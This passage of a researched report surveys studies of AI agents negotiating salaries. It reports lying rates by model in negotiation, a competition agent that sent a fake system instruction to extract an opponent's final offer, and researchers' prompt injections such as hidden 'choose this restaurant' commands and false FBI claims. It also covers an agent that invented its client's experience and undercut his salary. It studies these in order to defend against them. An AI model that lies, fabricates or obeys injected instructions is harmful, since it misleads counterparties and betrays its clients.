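Zhu and colleagues used SnyderMed to test how much of the possible joint gain two negotiators could find. Twenty-three pairs of students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite business school averaged 87% of the maximum. The researchers then had each of 13 models negotiate against a copy of itself 20 times, both with and without added planning tools.

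The tools consist of two private steps that the model takes before each message. It first summarises the offers so far and infers the other side's priorities, marking which are guesses. It then chooses a goal, tactics and a package to propose.

| Model | Average without tools | Deals out of 20 | Average with tools | Deals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 19 | 97% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 20 | 95% | 18 |
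| Grok 3 | 85% | 19 | 96% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 19 | 90% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 20 | 86% | 12 |

Without the tools, three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With them, five did better and none did worse. But these averages leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counts as zero, the tools lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 75% to 52% and Grok 3's from 81% to 72%. Claude Opus 4.5 improves with the tools on either measure. The extra planning also seems to have overloaded some models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating its own result fell from 80% to 57%.

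In Hire Talent, students negotiated directly against GPT-5 with planning tools. The students had taken a semester-long course and had just been coached on trading across terms. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, they got 53.8% of the gain and GPT-5 got 46.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

GPT-5 did much better when price was the only issue. As the buyer in a property sale, it took 60.3% of the gain, and the student sellers took 39.7%. The students hadn't yet had the extra coaching, so the type of negotiation may not explain the whole difference. Most job seekers have had neither the course nor the coaching, and would probably do worse than these students against an employer's agent of similar ability.

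OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in PieArena. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) covers some later models, though not in hiring. As of spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made a deal in at least 97% of the cases where one was worthwhile, and never made one where it wasn't. They obtained 70–74% of the value that the benchmark's ideal negotiator would have.

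### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each model lied. They had GPT-5 check the transcripts against both sides' private instructions, without telling it which models had taken part. A statement counted as a lie only if the speaker presented it as a concrete fact and the instructions contradicted it or gave no basis for it. Lies included inventing a boss's refusal and misstating a budget or an outside option. Opinions, arithmetic errors and vague remarks such as "budget is tight" did not count.

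The table shows lies per 100 messages for selected models without planning tools. The first column combines results from Hire Talent and the licensing case, and the second comes from haggling over a contractor's price.

| Model | Several terms | Price only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 |
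| GPT-5 | 20 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 7 | 21 |
| o4-mini-high | 6 | 47 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3 | 12 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because even careful readers disagree about what is a lie. Two people checked 96 transcripts, and their counts of lies had a correlation of only 0.64. GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average. The larger differences are harder to dismiss. Most models lied more when price was the only issue, perhaps because they had nothing to trade and relied on claims that the other side couldn't check.

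In completed deals over several terms, the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain. A typical difference in lying between the two sides was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points, or about $500 a year on the $27,000 in the running example. The estimate leaves out negotiations that collapsed, and it doesn't prove that lying caused the larger share.

Some models also bargained well while lying relatively little. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked second of the 13 models overall without planning tools. With the tools, GPT-5 told 13 lies per 100 messages in price-only bargaining, down from 29, and still took 60% of the gain. But its rate in the other cases rose from 20 to 29, so the tools don't reliably make a model more honest.

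### Warm and ruthless agents

A large competition at MIT suggests that it matters whether an agent presses hard in a friendly or a hostile manner. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated against all the others over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

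The researchers had another model rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and, in the rental and job negotiations, earned more points overall. But when they reached a deal, they got less from it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more.

One agent told to use "ruthless tactics" did badly because opponents kept walking away. Another, called Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreements and claiming value. The practical lesson for a hiring agent is to treat the other side courteously while holding firm on pay.

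The result has limits because the participants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have differed from cold ones in other ways, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay however badly the other behaves. A candidate with no other offer is often in this position. An employer's agent should still be courteous to them, even if it wouldn't lose the deal by being rude.

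The overall winner prepared methodically before each negotiation, much as the PieArena planning tools do. Another successful agent sent its opponent a fake system instruction that asked for the opponent's best and final offer and promised to keep the answer private. This agent was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 4% on how its opponents felt about the negotiation. A hiring agent should never use this trick, because it is a lie designed to extract a secret.

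### What a high counteroffer risks

Agents in a competition lose only points when talks fail. To estimate the risk of losing a job offer by negotiating, Chotiputsilp and colleagues hired 493 recruiters and HR professionals in the United States and Canada to advise a software company. Each reviewed 16 candidates who had received an informal offer of $130,000 and made a counteroffer. The company's range was $115,000 to $155,000, though it said it would consider paying more for exceptional people. The researchers randomly varied the counteroffers, the sex suggested by each candidate's name, and whether the company had published its range.

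| Recruiters' advice | Counteroffer within the range | Counteroffer above the range |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary to offer | $138,184 | $152,775 |
| Accept the counteroffer | 56% | 25% |
| Reject the candidate | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Consider for a senior position | 57% | 66% |

The higher requests averaged about $28,000 more than the lower ones. Recruiters were much less likely to accept them in full, but they usually kept the candidate and recommended paying nearly $15,000 more. They also rated these candidates slightly higher for initiative, so a high request didn't generally make a bad impression.

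If the employer followed this advice, the extra risk would usually be worth taking. For a candidate with no other income, asking for a salary within the range would bring in an average of 92.3% × $138,184, or about $127,500, in the first year. Asking for more would bring in 87.9% × $152,775, or about $134,300. A candidate who can't afford to lose the offer might still reasonably prefer the safer request.

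The experiment compared larger counteroffers with smaller ones. Every candidate negotiated, so it can't measure how much risk a candidate takes by negotiating at all. The recruiters were also outside advisers who wouldn't have to work with the candidate or find a replacement.

### Advice that differs by sex or background

Asking for more helped men more than women. Asking for pay above the salary range raised recommended salaries by almost the same amount for both. But it raised the rejection rate by 5.9 percentage points for women and 3.3 for men, and it raised recommendations for a senior position by 5.8 points for women and 11.6 for men. Recruiters also gave men higher skill ratings when they asked for more, but didn't do so for women. When the company had published its salary range, the gap in senior recommendations nearly disappeared, mostly because men gained less from a high request.

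From these results, Chotiputsilp and colleagues estimated that a candidate's best counteroffer was about 12% above the first offer for women and 21–30% above it for men. On an offer of $130,000, that means about $146,000 for a woman and at least $157,000 for a man. An agent trained only to maximise its client's expected surplus could learn to ask for less on behalf of women, and so help preserve the bias that made the lower request safer.

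Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT what opening salary to propose for a new Google employee. They sent each version 98,800 prompts, varying the employee's pronouns, university and degree subject, and whether the employee or the employer was asking. All four versions gave significantly different figures by gender, though these differences were smaller than those by university or degree subject. The largest differences came from changing the model version or which side was asking.

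Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus to suggest an opening salary for jobs in Denver, changing only a sentence about the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. The suggested salaries differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested much less for women than for men, and tended to suggest more for an "expatriate" than for a "refugee".

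Both teams let the models reply only with a number, and newer models have replaced all the ones they tested. The results therefore don't establish how a current hiring agent behaves, especially one that looks up market pay first. A provider can easily test this, since Geiger and colleagues' 395,200 queries cost $107.60. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that an assistant with memory may know a user's sex or background even if the user leaves it out of the request.

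A candidate's agent should estimate market pay from the job, the location and the client's relevant experience, without using sex or ethnicity. If it has good evidence that asking for high pay is riskier for a particular client, it should explain the evidence and let the client choose. An employer's agent should respond in the same way when equally qualified candidates make the same request.

### When to press and when to stop

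For a principal who cares only about the average result, a simple formula gives the greatest risk of losing the deal that is worth taking:

> highest acceptable risk = extra gain ÷ (current surplus + extra gain)

When the employer has offered $116,000 for the office job, the candidate's surplus is $4,000, and pressing for another $4,000 is worth up to a 50% risk of losing the deal. Once the employer has offered $119,500 with remote work, the surplus is $13,500, and pressing for another $1,000 is worth a risk of about 7%. An agent should press hardest early, when its client has little to lose, and become more cautious as the offer improves.

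Pressing for more makes most sense when the agent has new evidence, such as better pay data or a real rival offer, or when the employer is still making concessions. If the employer says an offer is final and gives a believable reason, asking again with no new argument mainly adds risk. An agent can keep asking without tiring, but this may annoy the hiring manager, who may soon be the client's boss. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't reopen settled terms unless it has learned something important.

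The employer's agent also has to consider what happens after the candidate accepts. Suppose it pushes the salary for the office job down to $113,000 instead of settling at $123,500. The employer saves $10,500 a year, but the new hire is only $1,000 better off than with the rival offer and could easily leave for a slightly better one. Refilling the post at that salary through a recruitment agency that charges 20% would cost $22,600, more than two years of savings.

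## When AI agents represent both sides

On October 13, 2026, a YouTuber known as Graham Dot Zip posted a video of a job interview in which each side had an AI agent. Scoop Upworthy's *Man realized his interviewer was an AI bot* (2026) gives the fullest account. An agent called Pat interviewed Graham for a marketing manager job at Brightwell Home. Graham brought his own agent, Victor, and introduced it as his representative.

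Graham's agent, Victor, told the employer's agent, Pat, that Graham managed four employees and two contractors. Graham, a marketing coordinator who managed nobody, interrupted. He took Victor aside and said it could "turn up the volume" on his experience by about 10%, but had to stop making things up. When the talks turned to salary, Pat gave a range of $85,000 to $95,000, but Victor said Graham would be comfortable with about $60,000. Graham asked for $140,000 to $150,000 and left the agents to settle it. They ignored his figure, agreed to keep to the original budget, booked a second interview and spent nearly a minute saying goodbye to each other. Graham then withdrew his application.

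This is one staged case, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents fail like this. Dorn calls the video a "humorous spoof", and Tangermann (2026), in *Man Shows Up to AI Job Interview With His Own Helicopter AI*, describes Graham as a comedian, so he presumably kept the funniest take. It is also unclear whether Victor disobeyed an instruction about salary or never had one. InternetUA's *ШІ-аватар пішов на співбесіду замість блогера і сам знизив зарплату вдвічі* (2026) implies that Graham expected at least $140,000 from the start, but in Scoop Upworthy's account he names that figure only after hearing Victor's.

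Victor's request for $25,000 less than the bottom of the range is almost certainly a mistake. Pat, as the employer's agent, should repeat the range and ask Victor to confirm the figure with Graham. Pat doesn't have to bargain for the candidate, but profiting from the other agent's obvious malfunction isn't part of bargaining, and a new hire who later learns the range will probably leave.

### Checking whom the other agent represents

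An agent needs a way to check that the other agent represents whom it claims to, just as a candidate who gets a suspicious call from a recruiter can look up the company's number and call back. Anyone can run software that claims to hire for a famous company and asks applicants for their bank details. The agent also needs to know what the other agent is authorized to agree to.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) mentions a protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, in which cryptographically signed "mandates" govern payments by agents. An employer could adapt this idea by signing a short statement that identifies its agent, the vacancy, the terms the agent may discuss and an expiry date. The candidate's agent would check the signature against a key on the employer's own website, which it should find for itself instead of following a link in the message.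 A valid signature proves that the employer issued the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the vacancy is real.

The statement should leave out the salary ceiling, since "may agree to up to $135,000" would give away the employer's limit. But it should make clear whether the agent can accept terms or has to ask a manager. Otherwise the employer's agent could get the candidate's agent to commit to $121,000, then return with the news that the manager will only approve $118,000. If one agent can't commit, the other should make its own agreement conditional too. (Whether an agent's acceptance legally binds its principal is a separate question.)

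Without signatures, the candidate's agent can write to an address on the company's website and ask a person to confirm. It should do this before it sends anything more private than a résumé.

### Treating the other agent's messages as claims

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the counterparty's messages as text, so the counterparty can disguise a message as an instruction, which is called *prompt injection*. The fake system instruction in the MIT competition was an example. Bansal and colleagues wrote others for a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants' agents. One restaurant's description appeared to end, but was followed by a fake system instruction to choose that restaurant every time. In another description, the restaurant declared an emergency and claimed that its competitors were under FBI investigation. The researchers also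 wrote ordinary lies, such as fake awards and reviews.

An employer could use a job advert to tell every applicant's agent to state its client's minimum salary. The agent should ignore this instruction, because only its client and the provider may give it instructions. It should treat everything else the employer sends as a claim and record who made it. For example, it should write "The employer's agent said the budget is $118,000" rather than "The budget is $118,000", which it may later rely on as a fact.

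A model can still be fooled, so the provider should put the most important limits where no message can change them. A separate program can hold the candidate's minimum and block any offer below it. Such a program would have stopped Victor's $60,000 if Graham had given it a minimum.

An employer may have another reason to keep its limit from the model that negotiates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. They gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Even though they were told to get the lowest price they could, buyers with generous budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with tight budgets. An employer willing to pay $135,000 might therefore authorise its agent to offer only up to $125,000 and have a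 manager approve anything higher. The agent still shouldn't tell the candidate that $125,000 is the most the company would pay.

### Mistakes at machine speed

Zhu, Sun and colleagues also saw buyer agents go over budget, seller agents sell below cost, and pairs of agents get stuck in long loops. They capped each negotiation at 30 rounds. The models they tested are now old, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, was already old at the time.

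Victor and Pat's long goodbye did no harm, but a loop of concessions would. A faulty agent that asks for $131,000 and then gives up $500 every ten seconds would reach $112,000, the value of its client's other offer, in a little over six minutes. A person making the same mistake by email would take weeks and have time to notice.

Some simple rules would prevent most of this. The agents can limit the number of messages, stop after two exchanges without a new proposal, and use a closing message that needs no reply. The candidate's agent can also wait a day between reaching provisional terms and accepting them, unless the client has a real deadline. The wait adds little to a process that usually takes weeks, and it gives the client time to read the terms.

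Speed can also distort the choice between employers. In the restaurant market, every model showed a strong bias towards the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit, after subtracting what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that conversations with unsuitable restaurants filled the agents' context and produced poor early proposals, which the agents then accepted.

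Newer models may do better, but an employer whose agent makes an offer in four seconds could beat a better employer whose manager replies the next morning. A candidate's agent should agree with its client on a date for comparing offers, and ask employers to keep their offers open until then.

### When one side has the better agent

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from a market in which people traded their own belongings. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on Slack without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods in person.

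Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because the models were assigned at random, the comparison is much stronger than if people had chosen their own agents.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
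| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average item sold for $20.05, so having the better agent gained a buyer or seller about 12–13% of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Salaries would probably move by a smaller percentage, because published ranges and market data leave far less room to negotiate than there is with a broken bike.

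The people with worse agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A job seeker would find it even harder to notice a difference, since they see only one result. A provider that quietly moves free users to a cheaper model could cost them money without getting any complaints, so it should tell clients which model represents them and when that changes.

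Zhu, Sun and colleagues found a similar advantage for stronger models, and also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. This doesn't show that job candidates need the better agent, even though a candidate is in a sense the seller. The sellers in this experiment knew their own costs and could defend a published retail price, while in hiring the employer usually publishes the pay range.

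Liang and Xu found that the more capable model usually did better when both models came from the same company, but not reliably when they came from different companies. The best model from Alibaba's Qwen family was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' models, while Gemini kept 48%. Swapping which company's model bought and which one sold changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. On the $23,000 at stake in the running example, 18 points would be about $4,100 a year. An employer or job seeker therefore can't rely on a general ranking of models to choose a negotiating agent.

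Giving everyone the same model might not make them equal either. Liang and Xu describe a 2025 study by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote instructions for the same model, and the results reflected and even amplified the differences between those people. In Project Deal, by contrast, participants gained no statistically detectable advantage by telling their agents to bargain aggressively, once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices they had asked for. Both findings may hold if tone matters little but a clear account of what the client wants and could get elsewhere matters a lot. In that case, an agent that asks its client good questions would especially help people who don't know how to brief a negotiator.

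### How a shared provider could hold down pay

Agents can also cause trouble by being too similar. If many employers use agents from the same provider, their offers may converge even though the employers have never spoken to each other.

The simplest cause is a tendency that the agents share. When Liang and Xu had models from the same company negotiate supply contracts with each other, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Qwen. In hiring, the employer is the buyer, so if the same shares applied to the running example, the salary would be $125,800 with OpenAI's models and $118,900 with Qwen. The exact figures mean little because job offers differ from supply contracts, but a widely used model with a similar tendency could shift pay across a whole occupation.

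The effect can then compound, because a candidate's offer from one employer is their outside option when negotiating with another. Suppose a shared tool lowers every employer's offers by $4,000, so the candidate's rival offer falls from $112,000 to $108,000. If the second employer still has a ceiling of $135,000 and the two sides split the gain equally, the salary falls from $123,500 to $121,500. The second employer saves $2,000 without bargaining any harder. If the tool then uses the new salaries to estimate market pay, next year's offers start lower.

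A tool that learns from results could find this strategy by itself, without anyone at the companies intending it. If only one employer cuts its offers, it loses candidates to competitors and soon raises its offers again. If the tool cuts offers for all the competing employers, few candidates can get a better offer elsewhere, so the lower offers look like a success.

### What US antitrust law covers

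Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies to wages as well as prices, and competing employers that agree to fix pay can face criminal charges. Section 1 covers only agreements, so employers that independently decide to pay the same amount don't break it, even if each is watching the others.

Sharing a tool can amount to an agreement if employers adopt it on the understanding that their competitors will follow it too. Exchanging pay data through an intermediary can also be illegal. In 2022, the Justice Department sued three poultry companies and a consulting firm over exchanging information about plant workers' pay, and the companies agreed to pay $84.8 million. Federal guidelines from January 2025 warn that sharing pay information through an algorithm can also be unlawful, even if employers are free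 to ignore its recommendations.

Using the same software isn't enough by itself to violate antitrust law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. By then, the plaintiffs no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court found that the separate licences didn't restrain trade.

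A provider therefore takes a serious legal risk if it uses one employer's confidential salary ceilings to advise that employer's competitors, but much less if it advises each employer from public data and that employer's own records. A general-purpose model that tends to offer low salaries probably falls outside the statute, although it could hold down pay just as effectively. Antitrust law is poorly suited to that problem because there may be no agreement to find.

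Providers can avoid most of the danger by keeping employers' data separate and not training the agent on their pooled results. Each employer should also set its own pay range before it consults the agent. A loyal agent has no reason to protect competitors from paying more. If its employer needs someone urgently and can afford $130,000, the agent should say so, even if every other client is offering $119,000.

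### When job seekers share an agent

Job seekers could in principle do the same in reverse. If an agent told all its clients to refuse anything below $125,000, employers might have to pay that much. This would be harder to sustain, because there are usually many more applicants than employers, and an applicant who doesn't use the agent can take the job at $120,000. It might work in a small field where most of the qualified people use the same provider.

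Federal law exempts many joint actions by unions and employees from antitrust rules. A company that sells AI agents isn't a union, so it couldn't count on that exemption if it set a common pay minimum for competing applicants. Freelancers who agree on their rates are particularly exposed to antitrust liability.

A shared agent is more likely to hurt job seekers by using one's information against another. Suppose two finalists for the same job use the same provider, and one would accept $112,000 while the other needs $118,000. If their agents could see both numbers, the second finalist's agent might advise its client to give up, or the first finalist's agent might realise it could safely ask for $117,000. Either use would breach the duty of confidentiality, so the provider should keep the two clients' information separate and tell each that it may also represent their competitors.

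### A confidential intermediary

Most of these problems come from setting one advocate against another. An alternative is to have an AI that represents neither side look for ways to improve the deal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested this at Stanford with 344 people who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain.

The pairs first negotiated a deal by themselves. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and wrote a revised agreement, which replaced the first only if both accepted it. The economist Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a *post-settlement settlement*. The timing was important because people can reveal more once they have a deal. For example, a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, since the seller could hold out for more.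 Once the price is settled, the buyer can mention the deadline fairly safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Treated participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs (13%) with an inefficient deal improved it using earlier software. That software made the two sides reopen the negotiation themselves, while GPT-4.1 wrote the new terms for them.

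The 87% doesn't show that people gained much. The proposal kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms such as payment dates and help with transferring the domain. People may accept such terms because they are sensible, even if they add little value. Yang and Nyarko didn't measure what the new terms were worth, and they acknowledge that some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention people received in the interview.

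The experiment also leaves out trades that require a new salary, such as the earlier swap of an office job at $123,500 for a remote one at $119,500. When salary is negotiable again, people may be tempted to mislead the intermediary. Confidentiality protects them when they disclose their priorities, but it doesn't ensure that they do so honestly. In that swap, remote work costs the employer $2,000 and is worth $6,000 to the candidate. If the candidate claims it is worth only $3,000, an equal split of the apparent gain sets the salary at $121,000, which is $1,500 more than the candidate would get by telling the truth.

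Even so, trying the procedure in hiring would risk little, because either side can refuse the proposal and keep the original deal. As with any dual representation, the intermediary would need the informed consent of both sides. It should also delete what it learned once the negotiation ends, because employers hire repeatedly, and an intermediary that kept an employer's private limits could reveal them to the next candidate.

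### Matching without haggling

Another possibility is to replace negotiation with a fixed procedure that assigns people to jobs. The best-known is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Job seekers apply in order of preference, and each company provisionally holds its favourite applicant so far.

Suppose Ana ranks Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third, while Ben and Cara both rank Birch first and Alder second. Alder prefers Ben to Ana, and Birch prefers Cara to both Ana and Ben.

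| Round | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana to Alder; Ben and Cara to Birch | Alder holds Ana; Birch holds Cara and rejects Ben |
| 2 | Ben to Alder | Alder holds Ben and drops Ana |
| 3 | Ana to Birch | Birch keeps Cara |
| 4 | Ana to Cedar | Cedar holds Ana, and the procedure ends |

Ana would rather work at Alder, but Alder prefers Ben. The result is *stable*, which means no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their current matches. Job seekers can't gain by lying about their rankings, but companies sometimes can.

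Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared this procedure and four others with free negotiation in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to represent five job seekers and five companies, and ran each setting 100 times. In free negotiation, the agents talked for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject. One version paired the agents at random, and the other let job seekers' agents choose whom to approach.

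Deferred acceptance gave a stable result at least 86% of the time in every setting. Negotiation between random pairs never did so more than 60% of the time. When the job seekers' agents chose their partners, the rate was usually below 70%, though it reached 99% or 100% in a few settings. Agents that negotiate can therefore find a good match, but much less reliably than deferred acceptance.

The agents were also more honest than people in comparable tests. Under deferred acceptance, they submitted their true rankings about 95% of the time, compared with roughly 55% for human participants. But under the Boston mechanism, an older school-choice procedure that can reward lying, the agents often misreported their preferences, and many got better matches by doing so. Describing the same problem as a job market instead of school or nursery admissions also made them slightly less truthful.

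The experiment used tiny markets in which every agent knew everyone's preferences. Only the job seekers' agents submitted rankings, so it didn't test whether employers' agents would lie. No one bargained over pay either, so matching is a poor fit for a senior post where salary, duties and location are all negotiable. Matching suits a large intake of graduates into similar jobs at published salaries, where haggling mostly benefits the people with the best agents.

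US hospitals use a version of deferred acceptance to fill training posts for new doctors, and they set the pay in advance. In 2002, doctors filed an antitrust suit arguing that the system held down their pay. Congress passed a law in 2004 that protects the match from such claims. A company that ran a similar match for accountants wouldn't have that protection.

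## Employment and labor law

Employment law covers how each employer treats the people it might hire, whether it uses an AI agent or a human recruiter. No US federal statute deals specifically with AI in hiring, so American employers must follow older federal laws and a growing number of state and city rules. Lawmakers have written very little about agents that act for candidates.

### Screening applicants without discriminating

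Federal law forbids employers to reject applicants because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or age (if the applicant is 40 or over). An employer can break this law without meaning to. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a criterion that looks neutral is unlawful if it excludes a much larger share of a protected group than of other people and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job. In age cases, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

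Suppose an employer's agent gives interviews to 60 of the 200 men who apply and 36 of the 200 women. The rates are 30% and 18%, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under a traditional federal rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a warning sign. The employer may have a good defence if the gap comes from a test of a skill the job uses everyday, but probably not if the agent was marking people down for career breaks. The agent should record its reasons for each rejection, since an employer can't defend a criterion without knowing what it was.

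The federal government now opposes the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination laws, to stop using it in civil rights cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a June 2026 Justice Department memo attacking the Commission's guidelines on disparate impact. In a joint response, 14 state attorneys general said they still consider the doctrine enforceable, Mills reports. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991, and neither the order nor the memo can repeal a statute.

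### When an AI vendor is the employer's agent

An employer remains responsible for discrimination caused by software it bought. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether applicants can also sue the software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

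*California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2024) explains the July 2024 ruling that let the case against Workday continue. Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, employers could escape liability by handing the decision to someone else. Lin declined to treat software decision-makers differently from human ones. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

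The "agent" here is Workday, the company, not its software. In discrimination law, the test is whether the employer delegated a function, while the common law of agency also requires consent and control. Courts may therefore find it easier to hold a provider liable to the people its product rejects than to make the provider a fiduciary of the people who use the product.

Lin has since widened the case:

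- **Age.** In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. In March 2026, she held that the federal age law's ban on disparate impact protects applicants as well as employees, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite, so this claim would fail in the states they cover. Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal in July, according to the case page Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2023).
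- **California law.** In June 2026, Lin held that applicants elsewhere can use California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, point out that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on its customers' liability. It answers directly for what it does on their behalf.
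- **Disability.** The same ruling let one applicant argue that the tools treat signs of medical leave, such as gaps in employment, as a proxy for illness.

No court has decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminate. Workday says they look only at job qualifications, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the hearing is on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

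Workday argues that its customers choose which features to switch on and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Applicants reported rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applicants for any job get a rejection or silence, so that comparison is weaker than it sounds. Comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants would be more useful, but Bot Mutiny reports that the data Workday handed over doesn't include age.

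An AI agent that rejects applicants by itself, or settles their pay up to a limit the employer keeps private, takes over more of the employer's traditional role than a tool that ranks résumés for a recruiter. If Lin's reasoning survives on appeal, it will apply even more strongly to the providers of such agents, because they can hardly argue that the employer makes the decisions.

### Notices, explanations and human review

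Several states and New York City go further than banning discrimination and tell employers how to use hiring software.

| Rule | Main duties for employers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results, and give candidates 10 business days' notice | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California civil rights regulations | Avoid discriminatory automated decisions and keep records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
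| Illinois, HB 3773 | Tell applicants about the use of AI in hiring decisions | In force since January 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Give notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out when software replaces a human decision | From January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Give notice, explain bad outcomes, correct errors and offer human review | From January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Tell applicants that they are dealing with hiring software, which product it is and what data it uses | From October 1, 2027 |

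New York City's law covers candidate screening, so it probably doesn't apply to an agent that only bargains over pay. The audits it requires compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The employer in the earlier example would have to publish the women's 60% figure, but the law doesn't set a minimum for it.

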